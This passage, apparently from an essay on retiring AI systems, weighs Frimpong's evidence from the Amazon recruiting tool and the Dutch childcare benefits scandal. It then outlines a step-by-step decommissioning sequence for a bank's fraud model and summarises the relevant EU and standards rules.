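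The evidence is uneven. The first case is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and then abandoned. It gave applicants one to five stars and learned from past hiring, mostly of men, to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Frimpong admits that no public evidence shows what happened to Amazon's hiring afterwards, so any lasting influence on recruiters is an inference. It is reasonable to complain about the lack of records, but their absence cannot show that old habits survived.

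The second case is much stronger. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks. Frimpong reports that the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families, often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them, and in more than 1,600 cases removed children from their homes. The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

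The case shows that switching off a system does not undo its past decisions. It is weaker evidence of the algorithm's own lasting effects, because a parliamentary inquiry condemned the agency's conduct, and a harsh agency with paper files might have done similar damage. Frimpong's account also includes no measurements of contaminated records or lost skills. The argument is therefore well supported for past decisions, plausible for data and largely unproven for habits. An organisation could test for changes in habits by giving staff the same sample of cases before a system is introduced, while they use it and after it is removed.

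Frimpong distinguishes AI debris from technical debt, a term for shortcuts that make working software harder to maintain. Power Peg does not fit neatly into either category, because Knight had retired the function but not the router that contained it. An organisation that retires an AI system should look for leftovers in its software as well as in its files and routines.

### A decommissioning sequence

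Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawing a system. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that use personal data, offers a more technical checklist. Combined, they suggest the following sequence for a bank that is retiring a model for detecting card fraud:

1. Find everything that depends on the model. This includes programs that read its scores, data feeds that supply it and staff who use it informally.
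2. Tell users the date and move them to a replacement or to manual checks. For a critical system, run both for a while.
3. Revoke access by cancelling passwords, keys and accounts, including those of suppliers.
4. Keep the records that customers, courts or regulators may need, such as decisions, model versions, complaints and near misses.
5. Delete personal data that nobody needs any more, including backups and test copies. Archive the model's weights if an investigation may require them, and otherwise delete them.
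6. Review past decisions, correct wrong labels in customer files and give people a way to challenge what the model did to them.
7. Confirm that nothing still calls the model, and name someone to deal with problems that appear later.

The review in step 6 may need the old model to reproduce a decision, so the bank should keep the weights until the review is over. A model can also memorise personal details from its training data. Unless the bank can show that nobody could extract those details, it should protect the weights as it would protect the data.

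The last step takes longer than it seems. The bank can replace the model with an address that returns an error and records each caller. If a forgotten program calls at random about once a month, there is a 37% chance that a month will pass without a call, but only a 5% chance that three months will. To catch a program that runs once a year, for the annual accounts, the bank has to watch for a full year.

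Frimpong recognises that organisations have little reason to follow such a protocol voluntarily, because a frank record of mistakes, like an incident report, could help someone sue them. Frimpong recommends that regulators or large customers require it, with some legal protection for honest disclosure. Even then, the protocol depends on the organisation outliving the system. When a company dissolves, as Embodied did, somebody outside it has to keep the records and answer complaints, and that needs to be arranged and paid for in advance.

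### What the rules require

No general law requires the whole sequence. The rules are strictest about personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may not keep this data longer than they need it, though they may keep what is necessary for legal claims. The technical standards NIST SP 800-88 and ISO/IEC 27040 explain how to erase storage so that nobody can recover the contents. NIST's voluntary framework covers decommissioning more broadly.

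The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system reaches the market. Each member state must also decide how the documentation will remain available if a provider goes bankrupt. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Yang and colleagues write that the Act subjects companion AI to transparency rules rather than treating it as high-risk.

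Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of connected products to fix security flaws for a set support period, normally at least five years. It is due to apply in full from December 2027. A maker that is about to close will have to warn its users and the authorities, but it will not have to keep its servers running. According to Yang and colleagues, no country had given owners of companion robots a legal right to repair them by October 2025.
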